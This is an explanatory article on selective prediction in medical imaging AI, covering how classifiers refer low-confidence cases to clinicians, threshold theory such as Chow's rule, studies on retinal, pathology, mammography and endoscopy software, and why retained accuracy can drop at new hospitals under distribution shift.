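# Referring uncertain cases to clinicians: how it is meant to keep medical AI accurate, and why it can fail on new patients

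## How referring uncertain cases to clinicians is meant to work

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model decides only the cases where its confidence passes a threshold and withholds an answer on the rest, which in medicine go to a clinician. A program that reads eye photographs, for instance, might give a diagnosis for four in five and send the rest to an ophthalmologist. The aim is to keep errors rare among the cases that no human will check, while sparing clinicians most of the routine reading. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes this as a middle ground between software that runs unsupervised and software whose every output a clinician has to oversee. "Classification with a reject option", "selective classification" and "abstention" are other terms for much the same thing.

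The method assumes that a model's wrong answers tend to come with lower confidence than its right ones. This is most likely to hold when new patients resemble those whose data the developers used to build the model.

### From a photograph to a decision

Most of these models are classifiers, which assign each case to one of several diagnoses. For medical images, the usual choice is a convolutional neural network, which passes the image through successive layers of learned filters. A last step called the softmax turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, one for each diagnosis, and the diagnosis with the highest probability becomes the prediction (Lambert, Forbes and colleagues, 2022, *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*). *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (Sourav, Miti and Mony, 2026), for example, describes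 a classifier that takes one photograph of the back of the eye and gives probabilities for nine diagnoses, including glaucoma, diabetic retinopathy, retinal detachment and "healthy". It is meant for clinicians who have no specialist at hand.

Suppose such a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.46 for glaucoma and 0.41 for healthy, with the remaining 0.13 spread over the other seven diagnoses. An ordinary classifier outputs "glaucoma", as it would for a photograph with a glaucoma probability of 0.98. Selective prediction adds a check before the diagnosis is given. The software computes a confidence score, here the highest probability, and compares it with a threshold, say 0.85. Since 0.46 is below the threshold, the software withholds the diagnosis and refers the photograph to a clinician, but it still outputs "glaucoma" for the photograph with a probability of 0.98.

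In symbols, let h(x) be the model's prediction for case x, g(x) the confidence score and τ the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write the rule as:

decide h(x) if g(x) ≥ τ; otherwise refer

The cases that pass are the retained cases and the rest are the referred cases. Two numbers then describe how a threshold performs on N test cases:

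coverage = (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ) / N

retained accuracy = (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ and a correct prediction) / (number of cases with g(x) ≥ τ)

The referral rate is one minus coverage. If the threshold is low enough that every case passes, coverage is 1 and retained accuracy equals the model's ordinary accuracy, also called full-coverage accuracy. Many papers instead report risk, the average penalty for errors per retained case. If every error has a penalty of 1, risk is one minus retained accuracy.

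Moving the threshold from its lowest to its highest value produces the risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate among retained cases (risk) against the share of cases retained (coverage). With a useful score, risk falls as coverage falls. But risk can rise again at very low coverage, because only a handful of cases remain and one of them may be a wrong answer with a very high score.

### A worked example

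Suppose a model predicts 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and a threshold refers 200 of the 1,000 to clinicians. Of the model's 100 errors, 60 are among the referred cases.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained cases | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Referred cases | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| All cases | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The model decides 800 of the 1,000 cases, so coverage is 80%. It gets 760 of those 800 right, a retained accuracy of 95%, compared with 90% at full coverage. Its error rate on the cases it decides therefore halves, from 10% to 5%. A clinician has to read the other 200 cases, including 140 that the model had right.

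The gain comes entirely from how the score ranks the cases. If the software had picked 200 cases at random, it would have referred about 20 errors, and accuracy among the rest would have stayed at 90%. A perfect score would have ranked all 100 errors lowest, so all 800 remaining predictions would have been correct. Rabanser and Papernot use this ideal ordering as a benchmark. Under it, retained accuracy can reach 100% as long as coverage does not exceed full-coverage accuracy. Above that point, the maximum is full-coverage accuracy divided by coverage.

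Odds are another way to express this gain. Before referral, the odds that a prediction is correct are 900 to 100, or 9. Among retained cases, they are 760 to 40, or 19. Referral therefore multiplies the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. This factor, the odds multiplier, also equals the share of correct predictions that the threshold retains (760/900) divided by the share of errors that it retains (40/100).

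The 95% accuracy covers only the retained cases. The clinic's overall accuracy also depends on how many referred cases the clinician gets right. If the clinician gets 180 of the 200 referred cases right, clinician and model together get 940 of 1,000 right. If the clinician does no better on them than the model did, the total is back at 900.

### What can serve as a confidence score

The simplest score is the highest class probability, which needs no extra computation. Another is entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of diagnosis k. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the diagnoses, so high entropy means low confidence. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) points out that with two classes, both scores rank cases by how far the predicted probability is from 0.5,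 so they lead to the same referrals. With more classes they can disagree. Suppose the model splits one case evenly between two diagnoses, and in a second case gives 0.6 to one diagnosis and 0.1 to each of four others. Judged by highest probability, the model is more confident in the second case (0.6 against 0.5). Judged by entropy, it is more confident in the first (0.69 against 1.23, using natural logarithms).

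Unlike these two scores, two other methods try to capture uncertainty about the trained network itself. The first, Monte Carlo dropout, adapts dropout, a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. The developer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same image through the network many times, getting a slightly different answer on each run. Shrikumar and colleagues took 100 such predictions and used the variance in the probability of the leading class to measure uncertainty. The second method uses an ensemble, in which the developer trains several networks from different random starting weights. Because the networks settle on different solutions, they can give different answers to the same image, and strong disagreement marks a case for referral. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train every network and run each of them on every patient.

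Methods that need more computation are meant to catch cases that an ordinary classifier's probabilities can miss. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for withholding an answer. A case can be ambiguous, because patients who look the same have different diagnoses, or novel, because nothing like it occurred in the training data. An ordinary classifier learns which diagnosis goes with which image, but not which images are common, so its probabilities may not fall when it is given an unfamiliar image. Lambert and colleagues note that softmax probabilities reflect noise in the data but not uncertainty about the model's weights. One would expect uncertainty about the weights to be high for an image very different from those in the training set.

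In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) identify errors in the training labels as another source of ambiguity. Such errors are not rare in medical data. When Sourav and colleagues audited the public collection they used to train their classifier, they found 464 groups of identical photographs filed under more than one diagnosis, including 167 groups labelled both "glaucoma" and "healthy".

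### Chow's rule: where to put the threshold

The theory predates medical AI and began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied how to recognise characters blurred by worn type and electrical noise. Chow assigned a weight to each possible outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct recognition) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. In a second paper in 1970, Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections.

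The rule that now carries Chow's name takes only a few lines to derive. Let a correct decision cost 0, an error 1, and a referral λ, which lies somewhere in between. Consider a case whose most probable diagnosis has probability p. If the model chooses that diagnosis, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of deciding is 1 − p. Choosing any less probable diagnosis would cost more. Referring costs λ whatever the diagnosis turns out to be. Referral is therefore the cheaper option when

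1 − p > λ, that is, when p < 1 − λ

So the optimal policy is for the model to answer only when the highest class probability is above 1 − λ, and to refer the case otherwise. If a hospital considers one error as bad as twenty referrals, λ is 1/20 and the threshold is 0.95. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example of a test with two outcomes and a referral penalty of 0.2. The model answers "positive" when the probability of disease is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything between. With two outcomes, λ has to be below 0.5, as Hendrickx and colleagues note, because a coin toss has an average penalty of only 0.5 and referral would never be better.

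Chow's derivation assumes that p is the true probability, but a trained network only estimates it. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. The derivation also assigns the same penalty to every referral. That penalty has to account for the clinician's time, the patient's wait and any mistakes the clinician makes, and in practice these will vary from case to case.

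A hospital may be unable to weigh a missed cancer against ten minutes of a radiologist's time on a single scale. It can instead set the highest error rate it will accept among the cases the model decides and let the model decide as many as possible, or set the share of cases the model must decide and minimise the errors among them. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both formulations and Chow's cost model lead to the same strategy, which is to rank cases by the expected cost of having the model decide them and refer those above a threshold. The three differ only in how the threshold is set. Cases exactly on the threshold may need to be kept or referred at random.

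*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) introduced the term "selective classification" and the practice of plotting risk against coverage, and named medical diagnosis as one natural use. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked when a system could be guaranteed to make no errors on the cases it keeps. Their method keeps every candidate classifier that fits the training data perfectly and refers any case on which two of them disagree. If one of the candidates is always right, the method never errs, and with a finite list of candidates it refers few cases once the training set is large. For linear classifiers, an infinite family, they also constructed a situation in which any system guaranteed to make no errors must refer every case. The guarantee requires noise-free data, and clinical data are noisy, so the realistic aim in medicine is a low error rate.

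### Frozen thresholds and fixed coverage

Developers choose a threshold on development data, usually a validation set kept out of training. They need test data to measure how well the threshold performs. Clean test data come from the same source as the development data, while shifted test data come from another hospital, device, population or period. The accuracy gap is the accuracy on clean data minus the accuracy on shifted data. The gap before referral uses the two full-coverage accuracies, and the gap after referral uses the two retained accuracies.

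There are two ways to run such a test, and they measure different things. One is to freeze the threshold, so a cut-off of 0.85 on the development data stays 0.85 everywhere. Coverage may then change. A threshold that retained 80% of cases at the first hospital might retain half, or nearly all, of the cases at the next. Sourav and colleagues took a similar approach, fitting every threshold on their internal validation images and nothing on the external ones.

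With fixed coverage, the researcher sorts the test cases by score and keeps, say, the top 80%, whatever threshold that implies. This makes models easy to compare, since they all refer the same number of cases, but it hides any jump in the referral rate, because the rate is fixed. A clinic can't set this threshold in advance, because patients arrive one at a time and it doesn't know which score separates the top 80% from the rest until it has collected scores from its own patients. It could collect scores for a few weeks and then reset the threshold to keep 80% of cases, without needing any diagnoses. To reset the threshold for a target accuracy, it would also need correct diagnoses.

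Testing at fixed coverage therefore shows only whether the score ranks cases well. A frozen threshold also requires a given score to mean the same thing in both places.

### Measures of accuracy, and measures of confidence

Accuracy counts all errors equally, which clinicians seldom want. Health services often set minimums for both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who test negative. In a 2017 study of retinal photographs, Leibig and colleagues used referral to exceed the British requirement of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

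Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend heavily on how common the disease is. On internal test images, one of Sourav and colleagues' systems detected 139 of 149 eyes with glaucoma and cleared 115 of 124 healthy ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 93%. Of its 148 positive results, 94% were correct. If the system had the same sensitivity and specificity in a group of 1,000 people, 50 of whom had glaucoma, it would find about 47 of the 50 but also flag about 69 of the 950 healthy people. Its positive predictive value would drop to roughly 40%.

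All of these figures depend on the cutoff between positive and negative, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher disease score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers also apply the AUROC to confidence scores, where it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The two uses are easy to confuse, but a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

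Confidence scores are judged on two separate properties, calibration and ranking. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Calibration is commonly summarized by expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten, and averages the difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Ranking is how well the score places correct predictions above wrong ones, regardless of its absolute values.

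A model can be well calibrated without ranking its predictions well, or the other way round. Suppose the model in the worked example gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 to each of its 1,000 predictions. It would be perfectly calibrated overall, since it gets 90% right, but the score would be useless for referral because every patient would have the same one. Squaring every score would ruin a model's calibration but keep the order, so at fixed coverage the software would refer the same patients. Rabanser and Papernot found that the usual recalibration methods, which stretch or squeeze the scores after training, do little for selective prediction because they rarely change the ranking. Calibration still matters for a frozen threshold, and for anyone who wants to read 1 − λ as a real probability, as Chow's rule requires.

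### Three kinds of shift

Shifted data can differ from clean data in several ways, and each puts a different strain on a confidence score.

The inputs can change because a new hospital uses a different scanner or camera, or stains its tissue differently. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sets for this problem, includes tissue slides from five hospitals. The model learns to detect tumours on slides from some of the hospitals and is then tested on slides from another, where tumours look different even though the definition of a tumour is the same.

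A disease can become more or less common without looking any different. Shrikumar and colleagues note that a patient with a given set of symptoms is much more likely to have flu in flu season than at other times of year, so probabilities that were right in summer are too low in winter. They add that thresholds chosen on a validation set may not be the best for a test set with a different mix of diagnoses. The glaucoma calculation above shows how large the effect can be.

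Finally, the relation between input and diagnosis can change. When hospitals define a disease differently, the same image can have a different correct diagnosis. In the study by Sourav and colleagues, one external collection has the label "possible glaucoma", which they counted as glaucoma. Another has a separate category for suspect eyes, and they excluded those 68 eyes. A borderline optic disc could therefore count as glaucoma in the first collection but not in the second.

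A move to a new hospital usually brings more than one of these changes at once. Only the first has much chance of lowering the confidence score in an individual case, because the software computes the score only from the image and the trained model. An unfamiliar stain may lower the score, particularly if the score comes from an ensemble. A winter flu patient gets the same score as a summer patient with the same symptoms. If two hospitals define glaucoma differently, the same photograph gets the same score at both, so a threshold that retains it at one hospital also retains it at the other, even when the prediction is right at only one of them.

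## Studies in which referral raised accuracy

Referral has raised accuracy on several kinds of medical image, including images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The gains are largest where the uncertainty score flags cases that clinicians would also find doubtful.

### Retinal photographs

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in richer countries. In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) trained networks to detect it in photographs from a public machine-learning competition on the website Kaggle. Clinicians had graded each photograph from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form). The researchers used these grades to train one network to classify whether a photograph showed mild disease or worse, and another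 to classify whether it showed moderate disease or worse. They tested both on 53,576 other photographs from the same competition.

The confidence score came from Monte Carlo dropout. The prediction was the average probability over the repeated runs, and the uncertainty was the standard deviation. For example, the network correctly classified one photograph as healthy, with an average disease probability of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly classified another as diseased, with an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

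Leibig and colleagues then sorted the test photographs by standard deviation and referred the most uncertain ones. With 20% referred, the network for mild disease was right on at least 90% of the rest, compared with about 87% when they referred 20% at random. Referring by uncertainty instead of at random therefore cut the error rate by roughly a quarter, from about 13% to 10% or slightly less. The difference was already statistically clear when they referred fewer than 2% of the photographs.

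A doctor would hesitate over many of the referred photographs. Images with grades next to the boundary between "healthy" and "diseased" were over-represented among the most uncertain ones. Images from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye were also over-represented, although the network saw only one eye at a time. At one cut-off, these patients accounted for nearly 20% of referred images and only about 8% of retained ones.

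Referral worked less well when the researchers switched dropout off and ranked photographs by the entropy of the ordinary softmax output. For mild disease, referring up to about 30% of photographs this way gave a lower AUROC on the remaining photographs than referring at random did.

A second test used Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 retinal photographs not used in development. Referring 30% of cases raised the AUROC for mild disease from 0.936 to 0.968, compared with a rise from 0.889 to 0.918 on the Kaggle photographs, so the score still ranked cases usefully on images from another source. But Messidor was the easier collection. The networks met the British screening standards on it without referring anyone, while on the Kaggle photographs they had to refer up to 30% of cases, depending on the standard and the task. Accuracy did not fall on Messidor, so there was no loss for referral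 to correct. A later test on photographs from India gave the opposite result.

Leibig and colleagues also gave the networks 49,101 ordinary photographs that had nothing to do with eyes, drawn from 1,000 categories, and found that the uncertainty values overlapped with those for the Kaggle eye photographs. Dropout uncertainty is high near the boundary between healthy and diseased, where slightly different versions of the network would classify an image differently. An irrelevant image can lie far from that boundary and so get a low uncertainty value. A separate model that had learned what the training images looked like was much better at detecting the irrelevant photographs.

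### Lung cancer slides

The retinal study tested referral at fixed coverage. Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, instead froze their uncertainty thresholds before testing on slides from other institutions. They criticised earlier pathology studies for choosing thresholds by hand after seeing how uncertainty was distributed in the validation data.

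Their model distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which doctors treat differently. They trained it on 941 slides, one per patient, from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. The software cuts each slide into tiles about 0.3 mm wide, typically around a thousand per slide, and runs each tile through the network 30 times with dropout on. As in the retinal study, the uncertainty is the standard deviation of the predictions.

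The model then applies two thresholds, the first of which discards uncertain tiles. The average prediction of the remaining tiles becomes the slide's diagnosis, and their average uncertainty becomes the slide's uncertainty. If that uncertainty is above the second threshold, the model refers the slide. The researchers set each threshold by treating uncertainty as a test for wrong predictions and choosing the value with the highest Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

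Choosing a threshold this way requires knowing the correct diagnoses, so a threshold chosen on the test slides would seem to perform better than it does. The researchers avoided this with nested cross-validation. They divided the slides into three parts, tested on each part in turn, and chose the thresholds using only the other two. They split those two parts into five subsets, and each subset, held out in turn, gave one tile threshold and one slide threshold. They kept the lowest of the five tile thresholds and the highest of the five slide thresholds.

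The researchers then applied the model to two outside collections of lung cancer, one from several institutions (the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium, or CPTAC) and one from the Mayo Clinic. They also applied it to cancers of the same two types from other organs, such as the colon, breast and cervix.

| Test data | Full-coverage accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lung, CPTAC (416 patients) | 85.3% | 97.5% |
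| Lung, Mayo Clinic (186 patients) | 94.1% | 100% |
| Squamous cell cancers, other organs (700 slides) | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinomas, other organs (2,456 slides) | 76.3% | 95.2% |

These are some of the best results for referral under shift. Without referral, the AUROC was 0.960 in cross-validation on the original collection and 0.93 on CPTAC. Among retained cases, it was 0.981 and 0.99 respectively, so the gap disappeared by this measure. As intended, the model also referred a larger share of the less familiar slides, around 39% of those from other organs compared with about a quarter of the lung cases.

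Some of the improvement, including part of the 12-point rise on CPTAC, may come from better readings of each slide rather than from referring patients. The full-coverage figures come from a model that averaged every tile, while the figures for retained patients come from one that first discarded the uncertain tiles.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested the models on 4,015 slides of tumours that were neither adenocarcinoma nor squamous cell carcinoma, the only two diagnoses the models could give. The frozen thresholds flagged 3,153 of them (78.5%) as low-confidence. The other 862 got a confident wrong diagnosis, split almost evenly between the two cancers. When the researchers generated artificial slides halfway between the two cancers, at most 0.8% passed as high-confidence. That test was easier, though, because the models had trained on similar artificial slides with random labels but never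 on the unrelated tumours.

The method gave no benefit when one cancer was ten times as common as the other in the training data. Even the largest of these experiments had only 26 slides of the rarer cancer, so it is unclear whether the imbalance or the shortage of examples caused this. Either could be a problem in screening, where most people do not have the disease.

### Products that report only the clear cases

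Referral has come closest to routine use in breast screening. In the German programme, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the great majority show no cancer. Software from the Berlin company Vara gives each examination a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It classifies examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and leaves the rest to the radiologist without a suggestion.

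Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated referring uncertain cases to a radiologist, using past examinations, in a study that Vara funded. They set the referral thresholds on validation data from six screening sites and applied them unchanged to two other sites, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations. If the software had decided every case, it would have done worse than a single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. With the uncertain cases referred, software and radiologist together reached a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%. The software correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations at the new sites, close to the 60.7% at the original ones. Its AUROC on the cases it was confident about was 0.982 at both the new and the original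 sites.

As with Messidor, the new sites were no harder than the original ones. The AUROC on all examinations was 0.951 at the new sites and 0.944 at the original sites. All the sites also belonged to the same national programme, and the study counted only cancers that screening had found, so it did not count a tumour that both radiologists missed as an error.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites after the software went into live use. Vara had set the lower threshold to mark about 60% of examinations as normal, and the software marked 56.7%. Radiologists still read every examination, which provided a check on the software's decisions. They found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations marked normal, or about one in 5,800, compared with about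 one in 160 among all the women.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations marked normal, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher with the software than without it. This is largely because the software also warned radiologists when they had judged an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious. It will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

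In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for its AI to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, described this as a world first. A monitoring system sets the product's thresholds for each site, tracks equipment changes and daily performance, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if these signals go outside set limits.

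ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, does a similar job for chest X-rays, reporting only those it classes as normal with high confidence. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British evaluation in which the software cleared 9,821 of 37,048 normal X-rays, or 26.5%. It also cleared 426 X-rays in which clinicians had reported an abnormality, 15 of them clinically significant. Oxipit describes a Finnish study of 9,579 primary care X-rays, in which the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%. Both results depend on strict thresholds, which leave radiologists to read roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

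### Endoscopy: a large gain and a remaining gap

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of shift in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, using 6,746 endoscopic images of the digestive tract. Of these, 2,642 showed disease such as polyps or ulcerative colitis, and the rest showed normal anatomy. The researchers divided the images in two ways. In the random split, the 1,350 test images came from the same mix as the training images. In the resolution shift, they trained the networks only on the 837 images with the most common pixel dimensions and tested them on the 5,909 images with other dimensions. Resolution stood in for differences between devices and ways of processing images.

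The researchers averaged the probabilities from five networks and used the entropy of the average as the confidence score. They report results at fixed coverage, meaning they kept a set share of the test images, those with the highest confidence.

| | Random split | Resolution shift | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing referred | 0.966 | 0.683 | 0.283 |
| 75% referred | 1.000 | 0.852 | 0.148 |

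Under the resolution shift, accuracy rose at every step, to 0.727 with a quarter of the images referred, 0.775 with half and 0.852 with three-quarters. Referral multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 and cut the accuracy gap roughly in half, to about 15 percentage points. Even with three-quarters of the images referred, the networks were less accurate on the rest than the random-split networks were with none referred.

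The entropy score was less informative under the shift. In the random split, wrong predictions had a mean entropy of 0.509 and correct ones 0.095. Under the shift, the means were 0.406 and 0.290. The effect size that Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues report implies that a randomly chosen correct prediction had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 65% of the time (chance would be 50%). Using five networks helped little, since selecting cases by a single network's confidence gave an accuracy of 0.843 at the same coverage.

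The researchers ran a similar test on images of the larynx, and the model correctly diagnosed every patient in the quarter for which its confidence was highest. The test set had 73 patients, so that quarter is only about 18 people, too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

The two gut experiments differed in more than image resolution. The random split left about 5,400 images for training and validation, compared with 837 in the shift experiment. The collection also does not record which images belong to the same patient, so near-identical images could have ended up on both sides of the random split and made that test too easy. The initial gap of 28 points is therefore probably larger than a change of equipment alone would produce. But many of the wrong predictions had low entropy, whatever caused them, so referral did not remove them.

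Most of those errors were missed disease. At 25% coverage, specificity among the retained images was 0.985, but sensitivity was only 0.611, up from 0.461 with nothing referred (the paper also gives 0.417). Together with the accuracy of 0.852, these figures imply that the 1,477 retained images included about 200 missed abnormalities and about 14 false alarms. By the same figures, about 18 of every 100 retained images that the networks called normal showed disease, and no clinician would have looked at them. This casts doubt on Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' conclusion that the method reliably sorts out the confidently normal cases.

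## Why retained accuracy can fall in a new hospital

In the endoscopy study, the networks were still about 15 percentage points less accurate on the shifted images than on the clean ones after three-quarters of each set had been referred. A gap like this can remain even when the confidence score works as well as before. Referral multiplies the odds that a prediction is correct, so a model that starts with worse odds at a new hospital usually ends with worse odds.

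### The arithmetic of referral

Let a be the model's full-coverage accuracy, s the share of its errors that the threshold refers, and f the share of its correct predictions that the threshold refers. Of all cases, a fraction a(1 − f) are retained and correct, and a fraction (1 − a)(1 − s) are retained and wrong. Dividing one by the other gives:

odds of being correct among retained cases = a/(1 − a) × (1 − f)/(1 − s)

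Here a/(1 − a) is the odds before referral, and (1 − f)/(1 − s) is the odds multiplier. The multiplier is above 1 when the threshold refers a larger share of the errors than of the correct predictions. If the threshold refers a larger share of the correct predictions, the multiplier is below 1 and accuracy is lower on the retained cases than on the full set.

In the earlier example, the model was right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the multiplier of 2.11 raised the odds from 9 to 19, which is a retained accuracy of 95%. Suppose a new hospital uses the same model and frozen threshold, but the model is right on only 750 of the hospital's first 1,000 cases.

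| New hospital | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained cases | 530 | 120 | 650 |
| Referred cases | 220 | 130 | 350 |
| All cases | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The threshold refers more cases at the new hospital, 35% instead of 20%, but retained accuracy is still only 81.5% (530/650). Referral narrows the accuracy gap between the hospitals slightly, from 15 points to 13.5, but widens the relative gap in error rates. The new hospital's error rate is 2.5 times the first hospital's before referral (25% against 10%) and 3.7 times afterwards (18.5% against 5%).

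The multiplier at the new hospital is (530/750)/(120/250), or 1.47. If it had been 2.11, as at the first hospital, the odds of a correct prediction would have risen from 3 to 6.33, giving a retained accuracy of 86.4%. The lower starting accuracy therefore accounts for about 8.6 percentage points of the gap in retained accuracy between the two hospitals, and the smaller multiplier accounts for the other 4.8.

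The 8.6-point gap would remain even if the score separated errors from correct predictions equally well in both hospitals. Both would then have the same multiplier, so the first hospital's odds of a correct prediction would still be three times the second's after referral, as they were before it (9 against 3). A larger multiplier brings both accuracies closer to 100% and so narrows the gap in points, but the gap disappears only if every error is referred.

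To reach 95%, the new hospital would need a multiplier of 19/3, or 6.33, three times the multiplier that was enough at the first hospital. If the threshold still referred 220 correct predictions, it would have to refer about 222 of the 250 errors instead of 130. Multipliers this large do occur. Dolezal and colleagues achieved 6.7 on the CPTAC lung slides, though part of that gain came from discarding uncertain tiles. The multiplier in the endoscopy study was 2.7.

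### What limits the multiplier

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, worked out which score gives the best possible multiplier. They treat referral as a test between two hypotheses, that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong. For a case x, let p_c(x) be how common such cases are among the model's correct predictions, and p_w(x) how common they are among its errors. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the best score is the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x). Among all rules that refer the same share of correct predictions, referring cases whose ratio falls below a threshold catches the largest share of errors.

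Nobody knows the true ratio, so every practical score is a substitute for it. Heng and Soh proved that the highest class probability ranks cases in the same order as the ratio if, for every case, it equals the true chance that the prediction is right. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which only has to hold on average over cases with the same score. At a new hospital, the model's correct predictions and its errors both come from different images, so p_c and p_w change. A score that ranked cases almost perfectly at the first hospital may then rank them poorly.

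Lower accuracy and a smaller multiplier also tend to occur together. An example can show why, using a margin for each prediction. The margin is the prediction's confidence, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. The threshold refers uncertain predictions, which have margins near zero. If the margins at the first hospital follow a bell curve with 90% of them positive, and the threshold retains 80% of cases, retained accuracy is 95.8%. If the whole curve then shifts towards zero, without changing shape, until only 75% of the margins are positive, the same threshold retains 66% of cases with an accuracy of 83.3%, close to the figures in the table above.

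In this model the multiplier falls from about 2.6 to 1.7 only because confidence is lower on the right answers and higher on some wrong ones. Assuming equal separation at both hospitals is therefore optimistic, and even that assumption leaves a gap. Raising the threshold enough to reach 95% retained accuracy at the new hospital would mean referring about 86% of its patients.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows this more generally for symmetric margin distributions that meet a mild condition on their shape, which bell curves do. If the model is right at least half the time at full coverage, retained accuracy rises steadily as the threshold goes up. If it is right less than half the time, retained accuracy falls steadily. In the bell-curve model above, a group of patients on whom the model was right 40% of the time would have a retained accuracy of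 about 35% at the same threshold. Such a group can exist in a hospital where average accuracy is good, and referral would then raise the average while making the predictions that the group receives less accurate.

### Weaker ranking, and scores that cross the threshold

A multiplier can shrink because the score has become worse at ranking, or because the scores have shifted while the threshold stayed the same. The shares s and f help to tell these apart. If every score drops by the same amount, more errors and more correct predictions fall below the threshold, so s and f both rise; if every score rises by the same amount, both fall. In the worked example, s fell from 60% to 52% while f rose from 16% to 29%. A uniform shift can't move s and f in opposite directions, so the ranking must have become worse.

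*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) shows that confidence can become less useful for ranking predictions as satellite images degrade. The study degraded images in steps, for example with clouds or motion blur, and withheld the 10% of predictions in which each model had least confidence. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the damage became more severe. For the most overconfident models, withholding predictions then lowered accuracy. The models were making their errors with high confidence, so withholding the least confident predictions removed too few errors.

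Scores can also shift while still ranking cases as well as before. Overconfidence on unfamiliar images raises the scores, so a system with a fixed threshold retains cases it should refer. In the bell-curve model, if scores at the new hospital rose enough for the system to retain 87% of cases instead of 66%, retained accuracy would fall from 83% to 78%. Resetting the threshold to retain 66% again would bring accuracy back only to 83%.

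Most published comparisons would miss such a movement, because they test scores at fixed coverage or average over all coverages. *SIEVES* (2026), a study of software that answers questions about images, also ran a stricter test, choosing one threshold for each method on 3,695 held-out answers from one model and applying it unchanged to another model's answers on five other datasets. The thresholds carried over in many settings, but the researchers concluded that this did not guarantee that error rates would stay within a limit after a shift.

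### A different mix of patients, or a different definition of disease

Retained accuracy can also fall when every image looks familiar. Suppose that 200 of the first hospital's 1,000 patients have the disease. The threshold retains 160 of them, and the model is right on 136. It also retains 640 of the 800 healthy people, and the model is right on 624. The model is therefore right on 760 of the 800 retained cases, which is the 95% accuracy in the example.

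At another hospital, half of the 1,000 patients have the disease, but the sick patients resemble those at the first hospital, as do the healthy ones. The threshold now retains 400 sick and 400 healthy patients, and the model is correct on 340 of the sick and 390 of the healthy. Retained accuracy drops to 730/800, or 91.3%, because the model is less accurate on sick patients, who now make up a larger share of the retained cases. The referral rate is still 20%, so monitoring it would not reveal the drop, but the hospital would notice the model predicting disease much more often than at the first hospital. If the second hospital had fewer sick patients than the first, retained accuracy would have risen.

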